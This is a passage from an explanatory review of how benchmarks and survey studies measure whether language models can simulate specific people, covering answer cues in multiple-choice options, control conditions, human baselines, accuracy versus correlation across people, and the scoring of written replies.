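The scores don't settle whether GPT-5 wrote the Telegram options either. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, the model with the highest average, scored 53.9 per cent on the microblogs, 84.4 on Telegram and 90.2 on the novels. The novels, where a model certainly wrote the distractors, were the easiest, and the Telegram score was closer to the novels score than to the microblogs score. One would expect this if GPT-5 had written the Telegram options. But the three sources also differ in language, in how the designers selected the material and in how much a model might know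 about the target from its training, and any of these differences could produce the same order.

Wrong options can also be actions the same person might have taken instead. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a test like this, LifeChoices, with 1,462 decisions by characters from 388 novels. The model reads about the character and the situation, then selects the option that best fits what the character decided in the book. All the options belong to one character, so picking out a voice doesn't help, and the task is closer to predicting a choice than to recognising a reply. Designers could build similar tests for real people wherever there is a record of what someone decided and what else they could have done.

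### The human baseline

To see how hard the microblog items are, Du and colleagues gave 50 of them to three annotators and compared their results with GPT-5-Chat's. The intervals below are 95 per cent Wilson intervals, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample.

| | Accuracy | Items right out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.60 | 30 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
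| Average annotator | 0.64 | 32 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.66 | 33 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

The interval for the average annotator is a little too wide, because three people gave 150 answers in all. Treating those answers as independent would give an interval of 0.56 to 0.71, which is too narrow because the annotators saw the same items and often agreed. Even that narrower interval includes the model's 0.60.

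When everyone answers the same items, there can be a real difference even if the intervals overlap, so a paired comparison is fairer. The majority vote got three more items right than the model. The evidence that the humans were better is strongest if the two differed in correctness on only those three items. Even then, if neither side were actually better, all three would favour the same side a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). The data therefore don't show that GPT-5-Chat was below the human level on this task, or that it had reached it. If the model and the majority vote differ in correctness on a fifth of items, a test would need about 430 items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a six-point gap.

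The abstract of the 2025 version of the paper described the average performance of language models as "considerably below the human baseline". The abstract in the Findings of ACL 2026 omits this claim. The claim was more defensible for the seven tested models together, which averaged 41 per cent on the microblog items. But that average covers all the microblog items, and the 50 that the annotators saw were probably easier. GPT-5-Chat got 60 per cent on those 50 and only 46.9 per cent on the full set. If the 50 items had been drawn at random, a model with a true accuracy of 46.9 per cent would get 30 or more right only about 4 per cent of the time. Part of the gap between the models' 41 per cent and the annotators' 64 per cent is therefore likely to come from the choice of items.

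The agreement between annotators is more informative than their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.690. If annotators used the four letters about equally often, two of them picked the same option on about 77 per cent of items. They can't both have been right on more than 64 per cent, so they chose the same wrong reply on at least 13 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the three distractors, they would have done so on only about 4 per cent.

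So some distractors seemed more typical of the target person than the person's own reply. The user may have been acting out of character, or the annotators may have followed their instructions to imagine being the user and pick the reply they would most likely choose. As with "Big mistake", that can lead even someone who understands the user well to a wrong answer.

Newer models score higher, but their results can't be compared with this baseline. Sun and colleagues reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.4 scored 0.640 on TwinVoice and the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 0.230, which is about what guessing among four options would give. GPT-5.4's score happens to equal the annotators' average, but the annotators worked on the microblogs, and the results table gives each model a single TwinVoice score that doesn't separate the microblogs from the novels, on which earlier models scored far higher.

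The annotators were also strangers to the people whose replies they were trying to find. Like the model, they had only the history, so 0.64 estimates how well a careful outsider can recognise someone from old posts. Dorte's brother might know that she takes the train on Tuesdays and complained about the machines at dinner. He would probably do better, and his score would be a more suitable standard for a claim that a model knows her. Researchers can't get such a baseline from scraped microblogs because they don't know who the users' friends and relatives are. They would have to recruit the target persons and ask each to bring someone who knows them well.

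## Getting the right option without knowing the person

Suppose the designers of Dorte's item had asked a language model for the three wrong replies, and it had written these:

- "I think closing the ticket office would be a mistake, as many older residents depend on it."
- "It's time to embrace modern technology and make the station more efficient."
- "The council should consult passengers before making such an important decision."

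Someone who has never read Dorte's posts can pick out her own reply among them, because it is the only one that mentions a particular day and the only one that sounds like a person typing on a forum. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports the same pattern for ordinary test questions, where the distractors that different models wrote resembled one another and generally differed from those that people had written. The reference response can therefore stand out from the distractors, and TwinVoice's items from novels carry the same risk.

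Options can also give the answer away by being too similar. Suppose a test asks what Dorte recorded about the buses, and a model writes the wrong options by changing the right one:

- A. Nine late buses in March
- B. No late buses in March
- C. Nine late buses in May
- D. Nine cancelled buses in March

Three of the four options contain "nine", three contain "late" and three contain "March". Only A contains all three, so a reader can find the answer by choosing the most common version of each detail.

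Length is another cue, because a true answer often needs a qualification that an invented one lacks. Models also tend to choose options in certain positions more often than others. Shuffling the options stops this bias from helping a model that has no information about the person, since a model that always picks A will be right a quarter of the time. But the answer's position may still determine whether a model with some information gets an item right.

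Designers can remove the cues in the texts by treating all four replies alike. If they pick Dorte at random from the people who answered the post and take the distractors from the rest, the four texts alone contain no information about which one is hers. Guessing from the options alone then can't average more than 25 per cent. Filtering only the target people brings the cues back. If designers choose only targets who write long, unusual replies but take distractors from everybody, the longest and most unusual reply is a good guess.

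### How much the options give away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured these cues in well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then scored it on items it had not trained on.

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, the trained model got 39 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU to ten options, using GPT-4 Turbo to write additional wrong ones. The trained model got 41 per cent there, against 10 per cent for guessing. On an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote both the questions and the options, it got 61 per cent. These tests differ in more than who wrote the options, but the results are consistent with models leaving stronger traces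 than human item writers.

Repairing a test is difficult. Picking the odd one out had worked so well on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, that its designers released a version with a single wrong option. The trained model still got 83 per cent on that version, where guessing gets 50. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its makers chose items that were harder for models to answer from the options alone, but after training, Qwen3-4B got 93 per cent on GoldenSwag and 87 on the original.

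These figures show that the cues exist, but not that a model taking the test normally relies on them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested models on the options alone, without training them on the benchmark, and those that reasoned before answering were still surprisingly accurate. Reasoning improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 cases. On the easier tests, the same models did much better once they saw the question, so cues can't explain their whole score. On a graduate-level test, some models that answered without reasoning did about equally well with or without the question.

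### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose a method called answer matching, which drops the options. The model gets only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer.

The researchers compared multiple choice with answer matching on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a program can check those answers by rule. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems both with and without options. The researchers then compared each grading method with the rule-based check, problem by problem, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice reached only 0.26. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, it marked Qwen correct on a problem that Qwen could not solve without options. Answer matching reached 0.97, even when the matcher, the model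 that compares responses with the reference answer, had only 1.7 billion parameters. The matcher needs the reference answer, though. DeepSeek-V3, which is hundreds of times larger, reached 0.98 with it and 0.72 without it.

For a persona benchmark, removing the options eliminates every cue in them but solves only part of the problem. Matching works on MATH because all correct answers to a problem are equivalent, so an answer that doesn't match the reference is wrong. Dorte, however, could have replied in many ways, so a mismatch with her reference response doesn't show that the model's reply is wrong. Chandak and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they moved from mathematics to general knowledge. They had to discard more than half of the questions because these had several right answers or were too vague without their options, and they say their results don't extend to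 questions with more than one correct answer.

Some questions about a person have one right answer, such as where she grew up or whether she has worked with a certain person. Answer matching works well for these questions, but they test knowledge of her biography more than the ability to respond as she would.

### InterviewSim: 86 per cent from a name

*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on real people. The researchers collected 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures, about 11.5 hours per person, and turned them into 671,424 question-and-answer pairs. The oldest 80 per cent of each person's interviews serve as history, and the test questions come from the newest 20 per cent. The main comparison uses 30,355 test questions and covers 100 people with more than 1,000 past answers each. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, plays every person.

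For the multiple-choice part, a language model reduces each real answer to a single fact, then writes the options: the correct one, its opposite, a nearly correct one with one wrong detail, and a plausible misconception. Some runs omit the misconception.

Three other measures apply to answers that GPT-4.1 writes itself. Three judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score these answers separately. They rate how much of the real answer's content the generated one conveys, from 1 to 5, and check whether it contradicts a summary of facts from the test interviews. They also infer one personality profile from the real answers and another from the generated ones, rating the person as low, neutral or high on each Big Five trait. The personality score is 100 per cent if the two profiles agree on all five traits.

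| What GPT-4.1 received | Multiple choice | Content (1 to 5) | Contradictions | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 85.9% | 3.27 / 2.21 / 2.60 | 7.1 / 19.9 / 16.3% | 71.0 / 71.8 / 79.4% |
| Wikipedia profile | 86.0% | 3.31 / 2.17 / 2.62 | 6.3 / 20.1 / 16.2% | 68.0 / 74.0 / 79.6% |
| 100 past answers to similar questions | 87.7% | 3.52 / 2.61 / 2.94 | 6.3 / 14.9 / 12.6% | 78.4 / 75.6 / 84.0% |
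| 1,000 past answers | 89.3% | 3.34 / 2.62 / 2.86 | 5.7 / 12.4 / 10.4% | 75.6 / 70.2 / 69.8% |

(Where a cell has three figures, they come from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, in that order.)

The model scored 85.9 per cent with just a name (top row) and 89.3 per cent with a thousand past answers (bottom row). The past answers added only 3.4 points, so the 89.3 per cent is weaker evidence of good simulation than it looks.

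Two of the published results suggest that GPT-4.1's prior knowledge of these public figures explains at most part of its name-only score. Li and colleagues sorted all 1,000 people into ten groups by number of past answers, which they also use as a rough measure of public exposure. If the score came mainly from memory, it should be highest for the group with the most past answers, but it was 85.6 per cent for that group and 87.0 per cent for the group with the fewest.

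The interview dates also suggest that GPT-4.1 didn't need to have seen the interviews to score well. About 91 per cent of the test questions come from interviews after June 1, 2024, when the model's training data ends. Even if it had answered every question from the older interviews correctly, it would have needed roughly 84 per cent on the newer ones to average 85.9. But people retell old stories in new interviews, so memory could have helped with the newer questions too.

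The wording of the questions and options probably accounts for much of the score. With three options, the name-only model got 88.2 per cent right when the correct option was the longest and 80.2 per cent when it wasn't. If these figures cover the same items as the overall 85.4 per cent for that format, the correct option was the longest in about 65 per cent of items (0.65 × 88.2 + 0.35 × 80.2 ≈ 85.4). The same calculation for the model with past answers puts that share at 84 per cent, so the published averages aren't quite consistent. But both shares are far above the one third expected by chance, and a program that always picked the longest option would do well on such a test.

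The fourth option also seems to make very little difference. Name-only accuracy was 85.4 per cent with three options and 85.5 per cent with four, and the model chose the misconception only 2.8 per cent of the time. Because the model answers questions from the same interview together, the wording of one may reveal the answer to another.

Li and colleagues did not run the test with the options alone, so nobody knows how much each of these cues contributes. They had a researcher answer 300 of the items with the source interview at hand, and the researcher's choices matched the answer key on 294. This is good evidence that the key is right, but not that answering an item requires knowing the person, since the researcher could look up the answer.

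The written answers leave more room for improvement than multiple choice. With 100 retrieved answers, the content score rose by 0.25, 0.40 or 0.34, depending on the judge. Each rise is about 14 per cent of the gap between the name-only score and 5. The multiple-choice score rose by about 13 per cent of its gap to 100. By this measure, the retrieved answers helped about equally on both tests, but multiple choice started much closer to the top. A 5 may not be attainable, since the real person might not give the same answer twice.

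The best history differed between the two tests. Giving the model 1,000 past answers in chronological order produced the highest multiple-choice score, but two of the three judges preferred the content of free responses written with the 100 retrieved answers. This makes sense if a longer history mostly adds small facts, which the multiple-choice items test. On personality, Claude and Gemini rated the model with 1,000 past answers below the one with only a name.

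With a smaller model, multiple-choice accuracy improved but written answers got worse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each person's past answers. Compared with the original model given only a name, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 74.4 to 79.0 per cent, while the content score of the written answers fell from 2.67 to 2.44 and contradictions rose from 14.7 to 16.6 per cent.

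### Controls

A benchmark can separate these sources of success by running the same items again with something removed or replaced.

| Control | What the model gets | Explanation that the control tests |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The options, without the question or history | The options' wording, length or make-up reveals the answer |
| No history | The question and options | The answer is what most people would say, or common sense suggests it |
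| Name only | The question, options and person's name | The model learnt about the person in training |
| Demographics only | The question, options and facts such as age and occupation | The answer is typical of people like this |
| Another person's history | The question, options and someone else's posts or answers | Any history of the same kind helps |
| Reordered options | The full material, with the options in a different order | The choice depends on position |

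For a private person such as Dorte, the name-only score should be about the same as the score with no history. If it is clearly higher, her posts may be in the training data, or the model may be inferring her sex or nationality from her name. The demographic control matters most for surveys, since full histories hardly improved on demographics in the later study of Toubia and colleagues' panel.

Shuffling the options randomly once is not enough. With four options, four rotations put the correct reply in each position once, and researchers can report how often the model picks the same reply in all four. InterviewSim shuffles the options only once, and a model given only the person's name was right 89.7 per cent of the time when the correct answer came first of three and 81.7 per cent when it came last. Giving the model the person's past answers narrowed this gap from 8.0 to 5.5 points.

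The wording of the prompt should be treated the same way. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave small open models 41 generic personas, such as "a lawyer" or "a religious person", and had them answer multiple-choice questions under 48 combinations of prompt wording and temperature. The phrasing of the task affected the answers more than temperature did. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Yet of the questions that a persona got right under at least one combination, it got only about 47 per cent right under all 48. This criterion is strict, since a single wrong answer fails it, and these were knowledge questions with no real person to match. Still, individual answers can change a lot while average accuracy stays steady, which matters when using a model to predict one person's answer to one question.

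### Separating out the history

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran two of these controls on real purchases from an online platform where people watch videos and shop. The model sees a shopper's search query and has to tell the product they bought from one they looked at but didn't buy. Guessing gets 50 per cent, and no model wrote the wrong options. On 500 shopping sessions, GPT-4.1 scored 68.3 per cent with no history, 67.7 with an equally long history from another shopper, and 79.3 with the shopper's own.

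The 79.3 per cent breaks down as follows:

- 50.0 points are what guessing would get.
- 18.3 points come from the query and the products (68.3 − 50.0).
- 11.0 points come from adding the shopper's own history (79.3 − 68.3).

The history therefore accounts for 11.0 of the 29.3 points above chance, or 38 per cent. GPT-5.2 had the highest total, 83.1 per cent, but the history's share was almost the same, at 37 per cent. Another shopper's history didn't help either model, so the gain doesn't come from having more text in the prompt.

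These are net figures. A gain of 11 points could mean that the history corrected 11 answers per 100 and made none wrong, or that it corrected 20 and made 9 wrong. Researchers who run both conditions on the same items can report the two numbers separately, which would show how often the history misleads the model.

Swapping in another person's history also changes what the history is about. A shopper who is about to buy face cream has probably looked at face cream before, while a random stranger may have been looking at toys. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using a task where a model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories, with six of the user's earlier articles as history. They trained small add-on modules that feed the history to a language model.

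Accuracy was 79.4 per cent with the user's own history and 69.2 with a random user's, a difference of 10.1 points (calculated before rounding). A model trained without any history got 77.1 per cent, so the user's own history added only 2.3 points. The rest of the difference arose because the wrong history lowered accuracy. Hiding the history from the model trained with it gave 74.5 per cent, and using that as the baseline would have made the gain look about twice as large. Researchers who train a simulator on histories therefore need to compare it with a model trained without them.

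Romanova and colleagues then replaced each user's history with that of another user who wrote about similar things. For users whose data had been part of the training, their own history was still 3.2 points better. For new users the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so there may be no advantage. Assigning news categories is a much narrower task than answering as Dorte, and knowing her habit of counting things might well give a larger advantage. To test this, a benchmark should replace her posts with those of another resident who complains about buses and cycle lanes, and should use people the model was not trained on.

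## Survey answers: accuracy against individual differences

Survey questions need no distractors, and a model predicts Dorte's answer correctly if it picks the box she ticked. But on many questions most people tick the same box, so a model can be right without any information about her.

Suppose 100 people in Dorte's town say how far they agree that the station needs a staffed ticket office, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Seventy answer 4, ten answer 2, ten answer 5 and ten, including Dorte, answer 3. A model that always predicts 4 is right 70 per cent of the time, which is that answer's base rate (the share of people who give it). But the model can't distinguish Dorte from her neighbour, because it predicts the same answer for everyone.

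Researchers score such predictions in four ways, and each bears on a different claim:

- Exact agreement is the share of predictions that equal the person's answer. It bears on the claim that the model gives the answer this person would give.
- Scaled accuracy is the partial-credit rule that Toubia and colleagues used, under which near misses still earn points. It bears on the claim that predictions usually come close.
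- Correlation across people takes one question at a time and compares predictions with answers over all respondents. It bears on the claim that the model knows who agrees more than whom.
- The variance ratio compares how much predictions and answers vary between people. It bears on the claim that a simulated group disagrees as much as the real one.

The table applies them to four imaginary models of the town. The second model correctly identifies half of the 30 people who didn't answer 4, but wrongly flags 15 who did. The last column shows the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the answers, which is how most of these studies calculate the ratio.

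| Predictions | Exact agreement | Scaled accuracy | Correlation | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for everyone | 70% | 90% | undefined | 0 |
| Half of the unusual answers found, 15 false alarms | 70% | 90% | 0.46 | 1 |
| The real answers, shuffled among people (on average) | 52% | 83% | 0 | 1 |
| Each person's real answer minus 1 | 0% | 75% | 1 | 1 |

The first two models have the same accuracy by either rule, but only the second has any information about individuals. Shuffling the real answers keeps their spread but destroys that information. The last model ranks everyone correctly but gets every answer wrong. To claim that a model predicts Dorte in particular, a researcher therefore needs both accuracy above the base rate and a clear correlation.

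### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind on the panel that Toubia and colleagues had surveyed. (The paper has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.) From April to June 2025, they invited panel members back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. They registered their 164 outcomes in advance. For each person, GPT-4.1 read the answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters, and then took the same studies in that person's place.

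Accuracy here is scaled accuracy:

Accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale)

Peng and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 less information, to see what the personal data added.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
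| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins beat random answers by 11.9 points, but GPT-4.1 beat random answers by 10.5 points without being told anything about the person. Hundreds of survey answers improved on demographics alone by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

The correlation improved more clearly, but at 0.197, the twins' answers still account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical question. Some of that comes from differences in the questions rather than knowledge of the person. The prompt that was the same for everyone reached 0.080 because some studies showed people different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences. The best setup Peng and colleagues tried, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, reached 0.232, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

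Correlation can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. On a question about feeling a lack of control, giving the twins each person's full history instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at ranking people by how little control they felt, but their answers were hardly any closer to the people's own.

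Studies also report a different correlation, usually much higher, which compares one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. If nearly everyone in Dorte's town wants punctual trains and hardly anyone wants higher fares, a model that predicts these common answers will get a high correlation for Dorte and for everyone else. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for six models on 17 tasks from the repeated part of Toubia and colleagues' survey. Accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. Correlations within a person across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than chance could produce.

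### Too little variation, or too much

In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Researchers call this under-dispersion. Peng and colleagues suggest that information about a person shifts the model's answer too little from its typical one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information, and 0.252 away from those of the people they simulated.

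Under-dispersion is a serious fault in a simulated sample, because a pollster who used the twins would underestimate how much people disagree. But it isn't necessarily a fault in a prediction. Someone who knows little about Dorte should guess close to the average, because a guess far from the average will often be on the wrong side of it. The predictions that minimize squared error have a standard deviation equal to that of people's answers multiplied by the correlation between predictions and answers. With a correlation of about 0.2, good guesses should vary about a fifth as much as people's answers do.

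*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed 133 questions from the 19 studies and found that the standard deviation of the twins' answers was a median of 0.63 times that of the real people's answers. The twins therefore vary too little to represent a population, but about three times as much as they should for the best guesses about individuals.

This helps explain why the twins are less accurate than a simple rule that predicts each person's answer to a question with the average answer of the other participants. Ahn and colleagues found that the rule scored 76.9 on a 100-point accuracy scale, and the twins scored 75.8. The rule was also more accurate in the three other datasets they examined. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the twins, since the rule needs other people's answers to the same question, and nobody has those answers for a new question. But it shows that accuracy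 in the mid-seventies isn't evidence that a twin has captured anything specific to the person it simulates.

The normalised accuracy of 0.88 from Toubia and colleagues' original test should also be compared with the accuracy of the average answer. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that test, the twins reached 89.0 per cent of people's retest accuracy, while the average answer reached 92.6 per cent.

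Widening the spread doesn't fix the problem by itself, and it can do some of the same harm as shuffling the town's answers. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, the median ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.93, but Ahn and colleagues found that the new model was worse at predicting how individuals differed on particular questions. When Zhang and Ma adjusted their twins' answers to match the overall human distribution, the correlations across people fell.

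*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) examines where the variation between twins comes from. The study used 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received 31 facts about each respondent: their country, nine life circumstances such as age and health, and 21 answers about personal values. The models then answered 15 questions, mostly on social and political attitudes.

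A regression on those 31 facts predicted 19 per cent of the variance in people's answers, but 70 per cent in Gemini's and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. The twins of two people with the same profile mostly agree, even though the people themselves often disagree. Asking GPT-5-mini the same questions again produced some variation, but only 12 per cent as much as the profile leaves unexplained in people's answers. Rerunning a prompt also can't show how a particular person departs from the profile.

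The twins' answers correlated with the real people's answers at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A fair ceiling is about 0.44 rather than 1, because the regression's estimate of the typical answer for each profile correlates with people's answers at only 0.44. The models reached about 60% of the regression's correlation using the same facts, without seeing anyone's answers to the 15 questions.

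### When more information helps

The best results for twins come from *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann's study of 500 members of the German household panel. The study tested three open models with five amounts of personal information, ranging from 38 demographic items alone to those items plus 728 other answers. It also varied whether the model read the original questions and answers or a summary, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

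Adding personal information helped much more than it did in Peng and colleagues' study. When Qwen 3 read the original answers and did not reason first, its accuracy rose from 70.6 per cent with demographics to 76.2 per cent with all the information, and its correlation across people rose from 0.265 to 0.504. With no personal information, its accuracy was 65 to 66 per cent. The highest accuracy in this study was 78.8 per cent, from Gemma 4, and the highest correlation was 0.590, from Qwen 3 with reasoning. Under-dispersion also largely disappeared. The average ratio of standard deviations was 0.99 for Qwen 3, 0.88 for Gemma 4 and 1.07 for Ministral 3.

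So twins can do better than those in the 19 studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the panel's questions reveal more about each individual than the personality and cognitive tests in the American survey. The difference in what the models had to predict probably matters at least as much. The 183 test questions were a random draw from the same questionnaire as the history, and only seven (3.8 per cent) concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about work, housing, income, family or migration. It is much easier to predict someone's working hours from her employment history than to predict whether she would trust a hiring algorithm.

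A correlation of 0.590 is encouraging for a company that wants to fill gaps in its customer records, but it is weaker evidence that the same model would predict Dorte's opinion of a ticket office. The full history added 8.6 points of accuracy over demographics on the third of questions that were hardest for Qwen 3 without personal information. It added 2.2 points on the easiest third, where the most common answer was usually right already.

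The relevance of a person's earlier answers seems to matter more than their number. When Zhang and Ma had models predict answers to a personality questionnaire, the models did nearly as well with only the earlier answers most closely related to personality as with all of them. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins captured far more of people's individual differences on ten questions about support for policies than on questions outside that task, although people were about equally consistent on both.

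A model may also copy the person's answer to a similar question. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested this with two surveys on automated and light electric vehicles. Their baselines reused the person's answer to the earlier question with the most similar wording. Three language models mostly did better than this, but their accuracy fell as they received fewer earlier answers, and in one survey it fell to the baseline's level. A benchmark that hides random questions from a long survey should include such a baseline, because surveys often contain several questions about the same thing.

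At the other extreme, giving a model a few demographic facts may not help at all. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, using data from more than 2,300 American respondents. The models answered each question twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a persona of up to eight facts, such as age, education, religion and income.

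| | Exact agreement | Scaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, plain prompt | 37.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, persona | 36.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 39.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, persona | 39.8% | 62.7% |

None of the differences between plain and persona prompts was statistically significant. The plain prompt is the same for every respondent, so its score comes from giving answers that many people choose. Taday Morocho and colleagues did not calculate correlations across people, so the personas may still have helped the models rank respondents without improving accuracy, as the full histories did in the 19 studies.

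Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, but newer models don't obviously do better with thin profiles. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave models 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questions about work. They compared 47 text-generating models, including releases from autumn 2026, on how closely the simulated group resembled the human one. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored clearly below an earlier one. It didn't score clearly above an earlier one in any line.

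Fourteen models of another type return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing an answer. All 14 predicted individuals' answers less accurately than other respondents' answer frequencies did. Part of the reason is that the profiles contain little information that helps predict those answers. Even a regression trained on other employees improved on the frequencies by only 1.0 per cent.

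### How much of the gap is human noise

People don't always repeat their own answers, so no twin could reach a correlation of 1. Some of the measured error certainly comes from this inconsistency. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) found that, across 68 questions from Toubia and colleagues' retest, twins tended to do worse on the questions people answered less consistently.

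Ahn and colleagues used the same retest to estimate how much of the gap could be due to noise. They subtracted the average answer to each question from everyone's answers, which left only the differences between people. About 61 per cent of the variance in those differences persisted roughly four weeks later. A model that predicted the stable part perfectly would therefore have a correlation of √0.612, or about 0.78, with a person's answers on one occasion. The twins' correlation, calculated the same way, was about 0.23, so noise explains only part of the gap.

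Of the 61.2 points in the stable part, only 6.4 came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 54.8 came from differences on particular questions. Dorte, for example, is unusually doubtful about ticket machines but not about parking meters. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of this question-specific part, and the twins recovered about 10 per cent.

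A better defence of the twins is that participants' earlier answers may not contain the information needed to predict their new ones. Peng and colleagues checked this with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, which they trained separately on each outcome using other participants' answers. Even when trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had seen no answers to the new questions but did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, which makes them useful when nobody has run the study yet. The results also suggest that a better model reading the same 500 answers would improve only modestly on the twins' correlation of 0.2, and that researchers would need to ask people about things closer to what they want to predict.

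### Whether scales keep their structure

Psychologists usually measure a trait such as extraversion with several questions, and the total is meaningful because people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. Digital twins could predict individual answers fairly well and still not reproduce these correlations between answers.

Zhang and Ma tested this with two Big Five questionnaires and four recent models. They worked out which questions went together in the people's answers and in the twins', then checked whether the groups were the same. They also checked whether each question was tied to its group equally strongly in both sets of answers, a property called metric invariance.

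On the first questionnaire, Gemma 4's answers sorted the questions into the five expected groups, however much information the model was given about the person. The other three models' answers often did so only after the researchers dropped some questions. No model achieved metric invariance. More than half the questions differed significantly between people and twins in how strongly they were tied to their group, and the ties were often stronger among the twins. On the second questionnaire, fewer than half differed, but the people's answers didn't form five clean groups either, so the standard of comparison was less clear.

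A twin and a person may therefore get the same openness score from different patterns of answers. Suchecki and Florès found that models' answers about attitudes were also more closely correlated than people's. Across their 15 questions, people's answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the models' along about five. A researcher who tested a new questionnaire on such twins would probably overestimate how closely people's answers to its questions are related.

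## Scoring what the model writes

A predicted survey answer either matches the box Dorte ticked or misses it by a measurable distance, but a written reply can be right in one respect and wrong in another.

Her real answer about the ticket office was: "Both machines were out of order on Tuesday. Ask me again when they've worked for a month." Compare it with two earlier imitations of her:

- The formal reply: "I have concerns about the reliability of the machines and would suggest a trial period."
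- The queue reply: "Queue of eleven at the desk on Friday. I counted. Bring on the machines."

The formal reply gives Dorte's opinion but doesn't sound like her, and the opposite is true of the queue reply. Researchers compare the replies with her real answer to test whether they match what she wrote, and the formal reply usually scores higher. They compare the replies with her earlier posts or a description of her to test whether she could have written them, and the queue reply usually scores higher.

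### A scale from 1 to 5

In TwinVoice, GPT-5 scores the model's reply against the person's real reply, using the five-point guide of Du and colleagues. GPT-5 isn't given the person's history.

The formal reply could get a 2 for a complete mismatch in style or a 3 for the right opinion in a flattened tone, since it fits both descriptions in the guide. The queue reply gets a 1 if the judge thinks it contradicts Dorte, or a 2 if it only distorts her view. It can't score higher than a 2, however well it captures her voice.

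The scale gives low scores to plausible replies that the person didn't give. Dorte might well have asked, "Who comes out to fix them in January?" Anyone who had read her posts would recognise this as typical, since she asked where the snow would go on the new cycle lane. But the judge isn't given her posts, and its instructions rule out new information and a different line of reasoning, so it would probably score this reply 2.

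This may be why the published scores are so close together. In tests from mid-2025, seven models averaged between 1.88 and 2.13. GPT-3.5-Turbo, by far the oldest, averaged 2.03, only 0.10 below the best model, GPT-5-Chat.

### Matching back

TwinVoice's other score for written replies reuses the multiple-choice options, but Du and colleagues describe the procedure in three inconsistent ways. Here, r is the model's reply, r\* is the real one, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distractors.

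| Where the description appears | What the judge compares | The model gets a point if |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | r, d₁, d₂ and d₃ with one another | r fits the person best |
| General judge prompt | Several candidates with a "Reference Reply" by the user | r is the candidate most like r\* |
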